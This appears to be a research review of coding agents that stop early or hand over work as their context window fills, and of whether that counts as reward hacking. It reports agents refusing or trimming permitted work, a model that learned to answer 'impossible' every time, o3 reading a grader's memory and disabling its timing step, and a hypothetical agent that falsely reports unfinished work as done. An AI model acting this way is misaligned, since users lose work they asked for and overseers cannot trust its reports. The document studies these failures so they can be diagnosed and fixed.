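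Lin and colleagues also measured how often a model wrongly declared a task impossible, the closest equivalent to giving up too soon. These errors were uncommon. On runs that went on to succeed, they made up 2.2% of forecasts by Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.6% of those by GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other models in between. Stopping can be a good policy when the forecast behind it is reasonable. If software had ended every run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

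This doesn't rule out overestimation as a cause of early stopping. The models knew exactly how much they had used, the token budgets for Sokoban and search were much smaller than a coding agent's, and the models made their forecasts outside the task, where nothing depended on them. An agent partway through a real job might judge differently. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because the Tower of Hanoi traces without a remark about length came with underestimates too. Underestimating may therefore be the normal tendency and the flagged traces the exception.

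Lin and colleagues' attempts to train better forecasts also show how a reward can teach a model to give up, at least in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to make the Sokoban forecasts. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a range earned up to 1.8 if it was narrow and contained the true figure. When the researchers first taught the model with worked examples, it learned to tell feasible from infeasible cases about 90% of the time. When they used reinforcement learning from the start, it ended up answering "impossible" every time, probably because it could seldom produce a valid range that earned anything, whereas "impossible" was right in about half the training cases. The larger reward for ranges was meant to prevent this, but it wasn't enough without the worked examples.

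## Agents that finish early as their context fills

Most of what is known about agents finishing early as their context fills comes from companies that build products on language models. These companies describe the behavior and their workarounds, but they don't report how often it happens. NVIDIA ran a controlled experiment on full context windows, but it mainly measured when models compact their history, not when they abandon a job.

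### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

When Cognition rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found that the model began summarising its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly to close tasks when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. This would suit an agent that was running out of room, but Sonnet 4.5 also took shortcuts and left work incomplete when it had plenty of context left.

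Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to itself near the end of the window, in files such as SUMMARY.md, and it wrote longer summaries when the window was shorter. In some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, so wrapping up early doesn't necessarily save tokens. It also sometimes paraphrased the task in its notes and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own compaction. A developer who accepts an early handover and opens a new session with only the agent's notes may have the same problem.

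Sonnet 4.5 often ran several commands or read several files at once, which used up the context window faster. It did this more freely early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition, an outside company, takes this as a sign that Anthropic's training made the model aware of how many tokens its tool calls would produce. Even if that inference is wrong, the pattern suggests that the space the model appeared to have left affected how it worked as well as when it stopped.

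Cognition first tried to fix the problem with forceful instructions. Putting them at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so the company had to add reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition doesn't explain why, but an instruction at the start may have less influence once a hundred thousand tokens of code and test output separate it from the model's next step.

Cognition also tried switching on a test version of the model's million-token window while capping Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. Cognition says that the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has 50,000 left (25%) in a 200,000-token window, but 850,000 left (85%) in a million-token window, even though the text in its context is the same.

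This is the best evidence so far that how much context a working agent seems to have left can cause it to stop early. Less context rot probably doesn't explain the change, since Devin could still use up to 200,000 tokens. But Cognition doesn't say how many sessions it compared, how it judged them, or whether the million-token version differed in other ways. It reports that the new Devin scored 12% better on its internal tests, but that gain reflects all the changes in the rebuild.

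### A precise but wrong estimate

According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. This is puzzling, because Anthropic's service writes the number of remaining tokens into this model's context after each tool call. A model that repeated the latest count would have been roughly right, and any error should have been an overestimate, because the count isn't updated as the model writes.

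Cognition doesn't mention the count or give an example of an estimate, so any explanation is conjecture. Devin may have used the model in a way that left the count out, in which case Sonnet 4.5 was guessing. Its guesses could still be precise, because language models readily produce exact-looking numbers. Devin also has its own compaction, so a low count from before a compaction could have remained in the summary. Or the model may have been forecasting, by subtracting the tokens it expected to need for the rest of the job.

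The right fix depends on which of these happened. If the count was missing, Cognition could have supplied one. If an old count had survived in a summary, the harness would have needed to delete it, since adding another number might have confused the model further. Logs of what the model saw just before each wrong estimate would probably show which happened, but Cognition has not published any.

### Why Anthropic restarted the agent

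In an engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports finding the same behaviour in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. The behaviour was strong enough that compaction alone did not produce good results on long tasks. To solve this, Anthropic used a context reset, in which the harness clears the context window completely and starts a new agent with a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps.

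In the harness that used resets, one agent first turned the product specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session to read. In the forty-file job from the start of this report, the handoff might list the twenty-two converted files, the eighteen that remain, any naming decisions and any failing tests. The next agent would read this and begin at file twenty-three with an almost empty context window.

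Compaction also frees room, so it should have helped if the number of remaining tokens were all that mattered. Anthropic says it didn't because compaction doesn't give the agent "a clean slate", but doesn't explain how this keeps the behaviour going. A summary might preserve the model's earlier remarks about running out of space, or describe the job as nearly finished because the model was already wrapping up when it wrote the summary. The division of work may also matter, because an agent that implements one feature and hands over can finish well before its window is full, while one that relies on compaction approaches the limit repeatedly. These are conjectures, and Anthropic reports no test that distinguishes between them.

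A reset depends on how good the handoff is, because the new agent knows nothing else about the earlier work. If the previous agent tried a library, found that it broke the tests and didn't record this, the new agent may try it again. Anthropic also says that resets add complexity, tokens and delay to every run, but gives no figures.

Anthropic no longer needed the resets with its next model, Opus 4.5, which "largely removed that behavior on its own", according to the same post. The company instead ran the model in one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's post about its service for hosting agents, says that the behaviour was "gone" when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight".

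Of the two descriptions, only "largely removed" allows for occasional early endings, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to remove a safeguard. Neither post gives a count. In the continuous sessions, a separate agent inspected each stage of the work against agreed criteria and sent it back if it fell short. This could have hidden a few early endings, because a feature that the coding agent had left half-finished would probably have failed the inspection.

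Anthropic also doesn't explain what changed between the models. It may have trained Opus 4.5 not to wrap up early, or the improvement may have come with better performance on long tasks in general.

### Later Claude models and another developer

The behaviour later reappeared in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 has a section headed "Rare cases of context-budget concern", which covers the offers to hand over and the trimmed work described earlier. A visible countdown is the most common trigger, so the company advises developers not to show one if they can avoid it. If the harness has to show a count, Anthropic suggests adding a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining" and includes an instruction to continue the work.

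This is a developer's observation, but it is informative because Fable 5 does not receive an automatic token count. A developer who sees the problem can remove the countdown and check whether the model stops offering to hand over. Anthropic doesn't say whether it ran that comparison or noticed the association in its logs.

The guides to some other models don't mention the problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the model follows instructions, calls tools and reasons consistently throughout its million-token window, and that it completes coding tasks without leaving placeholders. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* covers insufficient reasoning at low effort settings but not concern about running out of context. These guides concentrate on the behaviours that most often need adjustment, so they could omit a problem that occurs only rarely.

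Anthropic's general advice has barely changed since 2025. In its guide to prompting the Claude 4 models that year, Anthropic warned that Claude might wrap up its work near its context limit and offered a prompt to prevent this. Its current best-practices page, which covers all of its recent models, includes almost the same prompt. The page also lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor. That phrase could refer to stopping because tokens seem to be running out, or to the unrelated habit of announcing a step without taking it.

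Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar behaviour at Cursor, another company that makes a coding agent. A model they don't name began refusing work as its context window filled, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Changes to the prompt reduced the refusals. This resembles the Tower of Hanoi refusals more than Devin's unfinished tasks, because the stated reason was the task's size. The Hanoi models, however, refused at the start of a fresh problem, not as their context filled.

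Cursor can measure such a change better than most companies because it can give different users different versions of its harness and compare the results. One measure, the share of the agent's code that users keep, would miss early stopping because it doesn't count code the agent never wrote. Another uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied, which could detect early stopping when a user asks the agent to finish. Heule and Katz report no figures from either measure for this model.

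### Four models with control over their own context

Devoto and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 control over their own compaction and tested them with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The main benchmark, OfficeQA Pro v2, has 90 questions about the United States government's income and spending, which an agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. The researchers also used 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench Lite, where agents write code, run experiments and submit predictions.

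In the baseline condition, the harness compacted the history when it reached 80% of the budget. It kept the original instructions and the ten most recent events, such as tool calls and their results, and replaced everything else with a summary. In the other condition, the model chose which events to summarise and when. It was shown how full its context was, told to consider compacting only at 85%, and warned when the context neared its limit. The harness archived the original events, so the model could retrieve one if the summary had left something out.

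The harness enforced the budgets. If a request was too large, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and after three failures it counted the run as a wrong answer. An agent that ignored the warning could therefore lose evidence it had already found.

Some models did considerably better at small budgets when they controlled compaction themselves. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of the OfficeQA questions with automatic compaction and 56% when it managed its own context, a difference of about 31 questions. Opus 5.5, however, did worse than its baseline at small budgets. The gap between automatic and self-managed compaction narrowed as budgets grew, and on the machine-learning competitions it was small except at the smallest budgets.

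GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek used the control to compact at least once in 42% to 53% of tasks, but Opus did so in only 4%. After GPT compacted, its next request was typically smaller by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.1 for Kimi and 1.8 for DeepSeek. GPT went back to the archived events after 19% of its compactions, so some of what it removed turned out to be useful.

### What the models did after a warning

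The result closest to early stopping comes from runs with a budget of 64,000 tokens, which the researchers followed from the first warning until the model either compacted its context or gave a final answer. Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and returned an answer. The other three models mostly compacted. GPT read the compaction tool's instructions first in 69% of cases, DeepSeek inspected its event history first in 46%, and Kimi compacted straight away in 49%.

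Opus could have continued, because it had the same tool as the others, but it is unclear whether continuing would have improved its answers. It may already have found what it needed by the time the warning arrived, and Devoto and colleagues don't separately report how accurate these answers were. Its poor results at small budgets could come from stopping too soon, or from the harness deleting old evidence in the runs where Opus neither compacted nor answered in time.

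The instruction to wait until 85% may also have contributed. Opus almost never compacted with this instruction, but compacted regularly when the researchers removed it. If a model reads the instruction as general discouragement from compacting, it has fewer options when the warning comes. The researchers don't report whether Opus still tended to answer after the warning once the instruction was removed.

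Despite these doubts, the result is a reason not to infer too much from Anthropic's guides. The company's short description of what is different about Opus 5.5 doesn't mention context limits, but in this harness the model commonly responded to an approaching limit by finishing early.

### Compacting long before the limit

Removing the timing instruction also changed when the models first compacted. The table gives the median share of the budget in use at that point, with approximate token counts.

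| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | about 84% (108,000 tokens) | 29% (37,000 tokens) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% (212,000 tokens) | 40% (102,000 tokens) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | almost never compacted | 16% (20,000 tokens) |

GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. None of these models ended its task by compacting, so this was not early stopping.

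Whether compacting early is a mistake depends on what the agent loses. A model given no instruction about timing has to choose when to compact. It has good reasons to do so early, since shorter contexts take less compute to process and reduce context rot. With a 32,000-token budget and the timing instruction, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens over the whole benchmark than its automatic baseline and scored 43%, compared with the baseline's 41%. At 64,000 tokens, it processed 11% fewer and scored 57%, compared with 52%.

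Early compaction seems to have hurt two models. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 percentage points lower without a timing instruction than with automatic compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss, although Opus compacted earliest, so early compaction is not harmful in itself. The damage probably depends on what a model leaves out of its summaries and whether it retrieves the originals when it needs them. Kimi reopened archived material after 7% of its compactions and DeepSeek after 3%, compared with 19% for GPT.

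The 8-point loss amounts to about seven of the 90 questions, and the researchers caution that small differences may not be significant. They compared runs without an instruction to runs with automatic compaction, so the loss reflects both the timing and the model's choice of what to remove. The small budgets were also a substitute for longer tasks, which may fill the context window differently. These limits cast little doubt on the change in timing, which was large in three of the four models.

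Devoto and colleagues suspect that Kimi K3 compacts early because of the length penalty in its training. Citing the Kimi team's technical report, they add that an attempt received a reward of −1 if it exceeded the token budget set for the problem. Whether this would encourage compaction depends on which tokens the budget counted. Compacting early would save many tokens if the budget included the history that the harness sends back with every request. If it counted only what the model wrote, a summary would use up some of the budget and save nothing. DeepSeek and Opus also compacted early, so a peculiarity of Kimi's training can't be the whole explanation.

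### Telling the agent what happens at the limit

The simplest remedy for early stopping is to correct the model's false belief about the limit. A prompt on Anthropic's best-practices page tells the model that the harness will compact its context automatically, so it can continue where it left off. It also instructs the model to save its progress before compaction and not to stop early because of its token budget. If the harness does compact the context, this information is accurate and giving it to the agent does no harm.

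Anthropic publishes no measurement of how well the prompt works, and Cognition's experience suggests that a single instruction at the start may not be enough. The instruction may have to be repeated near the end of the context, since new messages push the original further back as the agent works. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 describes a kind of temporary message that could help. The harness adds a fresh copy after each round of tool results, and the service later hides the old copies from the model. Anthropic recommends it for a reminder about running tools in parallel, but the same method would keep a note about compaction close to the model's next step.

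NVIDIA's timing instruction is the only remedy of this kind with published before-and-after figures. They show that a prompt can greatly change how a model manages its context, but the experiment didn't test whether a similar instruction would stop an agent from finishing early.

The suggested prompt on the best-practices page goes too far in its final instruction, which tells the model never to stop a task early "regardless of the context remaining". An agent that can't finish a job, and has good reason to think so, should sometimes stop and report back. Lin and colleagues' agents could have saved tokens by quitting when they first predicted failure, and an instruction never to stop would rule out that saving.

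### Hiding the countdown

Anthropic advises leaving the token countdown out for Fable 5. This does no harm if the harness compacts the context automatically and nobody has set a spending limit, since none of the agent's decisions then depend on the number. It is riskier when the limit is real, because an agent that doesn't know it has 10,000 tokens left may start a large change and leave the program broken when the harness stops it.

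Some harnesses show the count for this reason. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* documents a harness that starts every user message with a line giving the tokens, money and steps remaining. In its example, the agent has 18,420 of 64,000 tokens and $0.42 of $1.50 left. By default, the harness switches to "graceful finish" mode when 20% or less of the budget remains, which would be at 12,800 tokens in this example. Bernstein's developers cite Anthropic's task budgets as support for the approach and send the same line to models from other companies.

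The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bernstein's line reports a budget that someone has chosen to enforce, and the operator wants the model to finish within it. Anthropic warns about models that respond to a count by cutting work short when nothing requires it. A harness could hide the size of the context window, which compaction makes unimportant, and still show a spending limit. It is unclear whether a model like Fable 5 would respond differently to the two numbers.

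A countdown may also affect other models less. It had less effect on Nabi and colleagues' coding agent, although that agent had little chance to stop.

A wrong token count would be worse than either choice. *What Anthropic Did This Time* (Dustin, 2026) relays claims from Reddit users that a fixed line in Claude's system prompt gave the number of remaining tokens as 40,000, whatever the true figure was. The users said that Claude gave shorter answers and stopped mid-task to recommend a new session. This is an unverified, second-hand account on a personal blog, so it is weak evidence that the line existed and weaker evidence that it caused Claude to stop. A developer could easily test this by giving an agent the same task with the count fixed at either 40,000 or 400,000.

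### Reassurance that may be false

Reassuring the model is harder to justify than informing it, because the reassurance may be false. Anthropic suggests a sentence telling Fable 5 that it has ample context. If a developer puts that sentence in the system prompt, it stays there however full the context window becomes.

Suppose the harness has no compaction and the agent has used 960,000 tokens of a million-token window. The agent starts a rewrite that needs another 60,000, and the service cuts it off two-thirds of the way through. Any files it saved will survive, but the rest of the rewrite and the summary it would have written are lost. The developer would have been better off if the agent had stopped at 950,000 tokens and handed over the work.

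Anthropic recommends the reassurance for harnesses that must show a count of remaining tokens. But as the count falls, it comes to contradict the statement that the model has ample room. The guide doesn't describe how Fable 5 resolves this conflict. A harness could avoid it by including the reassurance only while enough tokens remain for the task, or by replacing it with an accurate description of what will happen when the context window is full.

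In *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael raises a similar objection to Cognition's fix, the million-token window: "You're lying to the model about how much room it has". This is partly right. The model apparently didn't know that Cognition would intervene at 200,000 tokens, but its window really could hold a million, so a count based on the window would have been accurate.

How much this matters depends on what happens at 200,000 tokens. If Devin compacts the history and continues, the model's false impression that it has plenty of room does little harm. If the session ends there, the model won't have prepared for it. Cognition doesn't describe what happened at the cap, but it has its own compaction, which makes the first case more likely.

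The trick also hides useful information from the model. Sonnet 4.5 made fewer parallel tool calls as it approached its limit, which is sensible if one large result could fill the window. A model that sees 850,000 free tokens has no reason to limit its calls, so the harness alone has to prevent overflows.

### Saving the history and checking the work

Other remedies limit the damage when an agent compacts or stops too soon. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a permanent record of every event outside the context window, and the harness can read back any part of it. This helps with compaction because nobody knows in advance which details later steps will need. NVIDIA's harness has a similar archive. GPT uses it often, which suggests that a recoverable history is useful, at least for models that consult it.

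Starting a new session can also be reasonable. Anthropic's best-practices page says that its latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files, and that a fresh window is sometimes better than compaction. It suggests telling the new session exactly which progress notes, test results and version history to read. A proposal from Fable 5 to start a new session is therefore a nuisance mainly when the agent still has room in its context, or when nobody is there to start the session.

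A harness can catch unfinished work by checking the result without relying on the agent's account of it. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, so asking an agent whether it has finished is a poor test. In the company's application-building harness, a coding agent and an evaluating agent agreed on criteria before each stage (27 for the third stage of one project). The evaluator then used the running program as a person would and reported anything that failed.

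A short script would be enough for the forty-file job. It could count the files that still use the old library and return the task to the agent while any remain. This works regardless of why the agent stopped, whether it misread its token count, asked for permission it didn't need, or announced a step and never took it. The script needs a limit on attempts, because an agent that can't convert the last file would otherwise keep trying until it had spent the operator's money. A language model is a less dependable checker than a script. At first, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway, and it needed several rounds of adjustment before its judgments were reasonable.

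Model developers can also address early stopping through training. Devoto and colleagues argue for training models to manage their own context, and Igbinedion and colleagues reduced refusals on puzzles by fine-tuning. No published study has trained a long-running agent not to stop early and then measured how much more work it completed.

Developers can also keep using a remedy after it is no longer needed. Anthropic kept resetting the context of Opus 4.5 until it noticed that the model no longer needed the resets, and each unnecessary one used extra tokens and time. An outdated line in a prompt uses less of both, but it can have side effects. Anthropic warns that its instructions to Fable 5.1 to keep working without supervision may also make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request. When the company later simplified its application-building harness, it removed one component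 at a time and checked the effect on the finished product. Developers could test a reminder about context the same way each time they change models.

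## Does early stopping count as reward hacking?

A script that counts unconverted files can detect early stopping whatever the cause, but a developer who wants to train the model out of it needs to know why it stops. If the training reward favoured stopping, the developer should change the reward. If the reward was sound but the model never had plenty of tokens to work with in training, more varied training would help more. If the model is keeping to a budget stated in the prompt, changing that number may be enough.

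None of the researchers or companies discussed so far describes early stopping in general as reward hacking. Whether it counts depends on the definition of reward hacking and the kind of early stopping.

### Comparing what training rewards with what designers want

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which is what training measures, with the true reward, which is what the designers want. A policy is a way of behaving across all the situations an agent may meet. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that:

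proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

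Training with a length limit can create the same conflict. In the earlier invented example, a model is right 50% of the time if it answers now and 80% of the time if it finishes reasoning. With a 50% risk of truncation, continuing earns an average training reward of 0.40 and answering now earns 0.50. If the designers want right answers however long they take, the true value is 0.80 for continuing and 0.50 for answering now. The training reward and the true reward then rank the two choices in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

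That standard is easy to meet, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Their definition also applies to a pair of rewards rather than an action, so it can show that a length limit is open to exploitation, but not that a particular agent's handover exploits it. To show that, a developer would have to measure both rewards during training and find that the true one falls as the proxy rises.

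*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which could be the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

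Whether Zhuang and colleagues' decision models learned to reward hack depends on the choice of true reward. With the tightest training budget, the smaller model's accuracy on problems that often need calculation ended up lower than before training. If accuracy on those problems is the true reward, this looks like reward hacking, assuming the required correlation held. The same training would not count as reward hacking if the true reward were accuracy on familiar questions, which barely changed. A developer who also values short reasoning might be satisfied with both results.

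### Judging the action itself

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and an evaluation function scores it highly. The handover after 22 of 40 files meets the first condition, but probably not the second if the evaluation runs the program's tests.

*METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes much clearer cases. It republishes a post by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In one case, researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the grader's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time.

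METR also counted some attempts that could not have worked as reward hacking. On another task, o3 often wrote code to read answers it wrongly assumed it had access to. METR counted these runs because o3 might have learned the behaviour from reward hacking in training, but admitted that the boundary can be "surprisingly ambiguous". By this standard, an agent's handover could count even though it earns no reward, if there was reason to think that stopping early had been rewarded in training.

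### When the reward is sound

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes failures that can happen even when the reward is correct. Several goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training, and the model may learn one that its designers did not intend. For an example to qualify, the model must behave well in training but badly in a new setting, keep the abilities it needs there, and act as if pursuing some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

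One of their experiments closely parallels short token limits. An agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

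A language model trained only under tight token limits could go wrong in the same way. It could learn to answer after a roughly fixed amount of reasoning rather than when the limit is close, because both rules would earn similar rewards in training. They would produce different behavior only when the model had more tokens. This is a conjecture, but it suggests including some generous limits in training as a remedy.

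*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which a model becomes incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. The distinction affects the remedy. Better token estimates should help a model that stops early because it miscalculates how many tokens remain. But if the model has learned to finish before a countdown gets low, better estimates may only help it time its stopping more precisely.

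Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning is enough to make it do the task well. By that standard, the fine-tuning experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues also tests ability. After training, their model complained about length less often on seven-disk puzzles but solved hardly any more of them. It mostly lacked the ability to solve these puzzles, so its earlier refusals to do so weren't goal misgeneralisation. In Devin, however, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have had the ability, since Cognition reports that it worked normally once its context window appeared larger.

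### Four cases

The phone model that moved its reasoning out of the penalised block and into its reply was reward hacking, because its score improved without the reduction in total text that Bondarenko and colleagues wanted. This is so even if the designers wrote a bad rule and the model merely followed it, since the same is true of most reward hacks and none of the definitions requires an intention to cheat. It is less clear that this counts as early stopping, because the model kept working on the problem.

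A small experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* comes closer to early stopping. Besides the reward for finishing near a stated budget, the researchers tried one that set only a maximum length. The model learned to write very short responses that stayed within the budget but were unhelpful. If these responses earned the length reward while failing the task, the model was reward hacking by stopping too soon. The experiment was a proof of concept on number puzzles, so it shows that the exploit is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

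Not every strange result of length training is an exploit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained small models to compress their reasoning. When compression exceeded about 1.6 times, the models stopped reasoning and repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. The researchers say this minimised the immediate negative reward, which would make it a hack. But a Llama model they trained without compression also got stuck at the maximum of 4,096 tokens, so unstable training could explain both results.

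**Answering early under a real hard limit** is usually not reward hacking. When truncation is likely enough, as in the invented example, answering at once is the better choice. If the same limit applies after release, answering early helps the user as much as it raised the training score. Wen and colleagues explicitly trained BudgetThinker to finish within the budget, so a model that does so is behaving as they intended.

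The best argument against this verdict is that training gives the model no reason to admit that it ran short of tokens and guessed if the checker looks only at the answer. A lucky guess then gets the same score as a full solution. A user who would rather know that the problem is unfinished gets a confident answer instead, and that could count as specification gaming even though the decision to stop would still be sensible.

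Misgeneralisation is the most plausible label for the tasks Devin left unfinished with ample room in its context window, though the evidence is incomplete. The model could do the work, and stopping early gained it no visible score. It may have learned the goal of leaving a tidy summary before the window closes, which fits its behaviour better than saving tokens does, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. But it is easy to find a goal that fits behaviour after the fact, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether training rewarded stopping at that point.

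The main objection is that the training reward may have been flawed. If it combined partial credit with a length penalty, as conjectured earlier, the agent could have learned a reward hack in training and kept using it after release, when there was no longer any reward.

Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suggest this may be goal misgeneralisation, since the model may have seen few harmful requests in training. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If those raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was at fault and this isn't goal misgeneralisation. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the training records.

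Both faults may be present together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly as well. A length penalty might teach a model to stop slightly too soon on its training problems, and the habit might spread to longer jobs, where it does more damage.

**Reporting unfinished work as complete.** Suppose the coding agent converts 22 of the 40 files but reports that all 40 are done. If the person or program grading the work relies on that report, the agent earns a good score even though the user's task is unfinished. This is reward hacking under the behavioural definition, and there is a much stronger case for calling it that than there is for an honest handover.

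Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make the same distinction in their test with the missing article. They counted an invented summary as gaming only if it passed the checker and the model's answer did not indicate that the task description was missing. By that rule, an agent that says plainly that 18 files remain has not gamed the task, even if its decision to stop is inconvenient.

A false report of completion can also be a mistake. A summary written during compaction might record the whole job as finished, and the agent would then repeat the error. About halfway through a puzzle, the small model in *BeyondBench* reported that all its disks were in place, apparently because it had lost track of them. To tell a mistake from a hack, an investigator would need to check whether the agent's context still showed the work as unfinished.

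There is little evidence that a shortage of tokens makes false reports more likely. A newsletter post, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, describes research that amplified an internal signal labelled "desperate" in Claude. The model then wrote broken code and tried to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes with no change in how it presented its work. The post warns that the same could happen when tokens run low. But the post is a second-hand account, and amplifying an internal signal is very different from showing a model a low token count.

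Models may make fewer false reports if they are allowed to leave work unfinished. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, gaming in the missing-article test fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Developers of long-running agents could likewise treat an honest partial report as acceptable, though this might also encourage agents to hand work back too soon.

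### Four explanations

Devoto and colleagues conjecture that Kimi K3's early compaction is a habit learned from length pressure. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives this some indirect support. In that study, researchers trained models on mathematics with different caps on reasoning length, then tested them all with 4,096 tokens available. Raising the training cap above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on problems like those in training, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept improving as the cap rose.

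A cap used in training can therefore limit a model after the cap is gone, and a developer who tests only on familiar problems may not notice. But the researchers measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, not whether it stopped too soon. The models trained under short caps may instead have learned less mathematics.

Models can also learn when to stop without any reward. According to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the open model Hermes 4 collected 10,709 overlong reasoning traces, cut them at 20,000 tokens and added the marker that ends the reasoning. They trained the model to imitate these examples. Its scores fell on some benchmarks, so they chose a budget of 30,000 tokens for the final model. If a model trained this way stopped too soon, "reward hacking" would be the wrong name, because it learned to stop without a reward.

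**Misjudged token needs.** Igbinedion and colleagues offer this explanation for the abandoned puzzles, on correlational evidence.

Anthropic's task budgets and BudgetThinker's training are both meant to make models obey a stated budget. This obedience explains early stopping when a developer has stated a budget. It would explain Devin's behaviour only if Sonnet 4.5 treated the size of its context window as an instruction to finish within it, which Cognition does not suggest.

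**Imitation of summaries and handovers.** *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a short social media thread, suggests that Anthropic trained the model on the working habits of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code compacts long sessions into summaries, and its subagents communicate through files. Cognition infers from Sonnet 4.5's constant note-taking that Anthropic trained it to store information outside its context. If a model had seen many sessions end in a summary as the context window filled, it might write one whenever its window looked full. Such imitation explains the long summaries better than length pressure does, but both accounts are guesses by outsiders.

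### What would tell the explanations apart

The table shows the change each explanation most naturally predicts under four tests. These predictions are inferences, not claims by the people who proposed the explanations.

| Explanation | Raise the stated budget but not the real one | Remove the length term from training | Correct the model's token estimates | Tell the model that accuracy matters more than cost |
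|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from length pressure | Stops later, if the habit depends on the visible budget | Stops later | Little change | Little change |
| Misjudged token needs | Stops later | Little change | Stops later | Little change |
| Obedience to a stated budget | Stops later | Little change | Little change | Stops later, if the budget is advisory |
| Imitation of handovers | Stops later, if the examples ended near the limit | Little change | Little change | Little change |
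| **Has anyone run the test?** | Roughly, in Devin and on single answers | Roughly, on single answers | No | No |

Under all four explanations, raising the stated budget should delay stopping. Cognition's million-token window is a rough test of this, so the result shows that the apparent budget affects when a model stops, but not which explanation is correct. The same is true of experiments that change a number in the prompt for a single answer.

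Removing the length term is more informative. Zhuang and colleagues did this for single decisions, and their results support the length-pressure explanation for their models. That explanation may not hold for unfinished coding jobs.

Nobody has corrected a model's token estimates and then measured when it stops. Igbinedion and colleagues filtered their training data for remarks about length, not for wrong estimates. Lin and colleagues trained a model to forecast better but didn't test whether it then stopped at better times. In a simple version of the missing experiment, the harness could calculate the tokens needed for the rest of a job and show the agent the result.

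The easiest test would be to tell the model to put accuracy ahead of saving tokens. In the nearest published result, Devoto and colleagues told four models to wait until the context was 85% full, which changed when three of them compacted. However, that instruction specified when to act rather than what to prioritize. A proper test would also need a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, since Nabi and colleagues found that adding one could change an agent's success rate.

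The imitation explanation has no distinctive prediction in any of the four columns. To test it, a developer would have to train a model without sessions that end in a summary and see whether it still stops early. The causes may also combine. A model could learn from examples to summarise near the limit and also misjudge how near the limit is, so fixing only one of these faults would only partly help.

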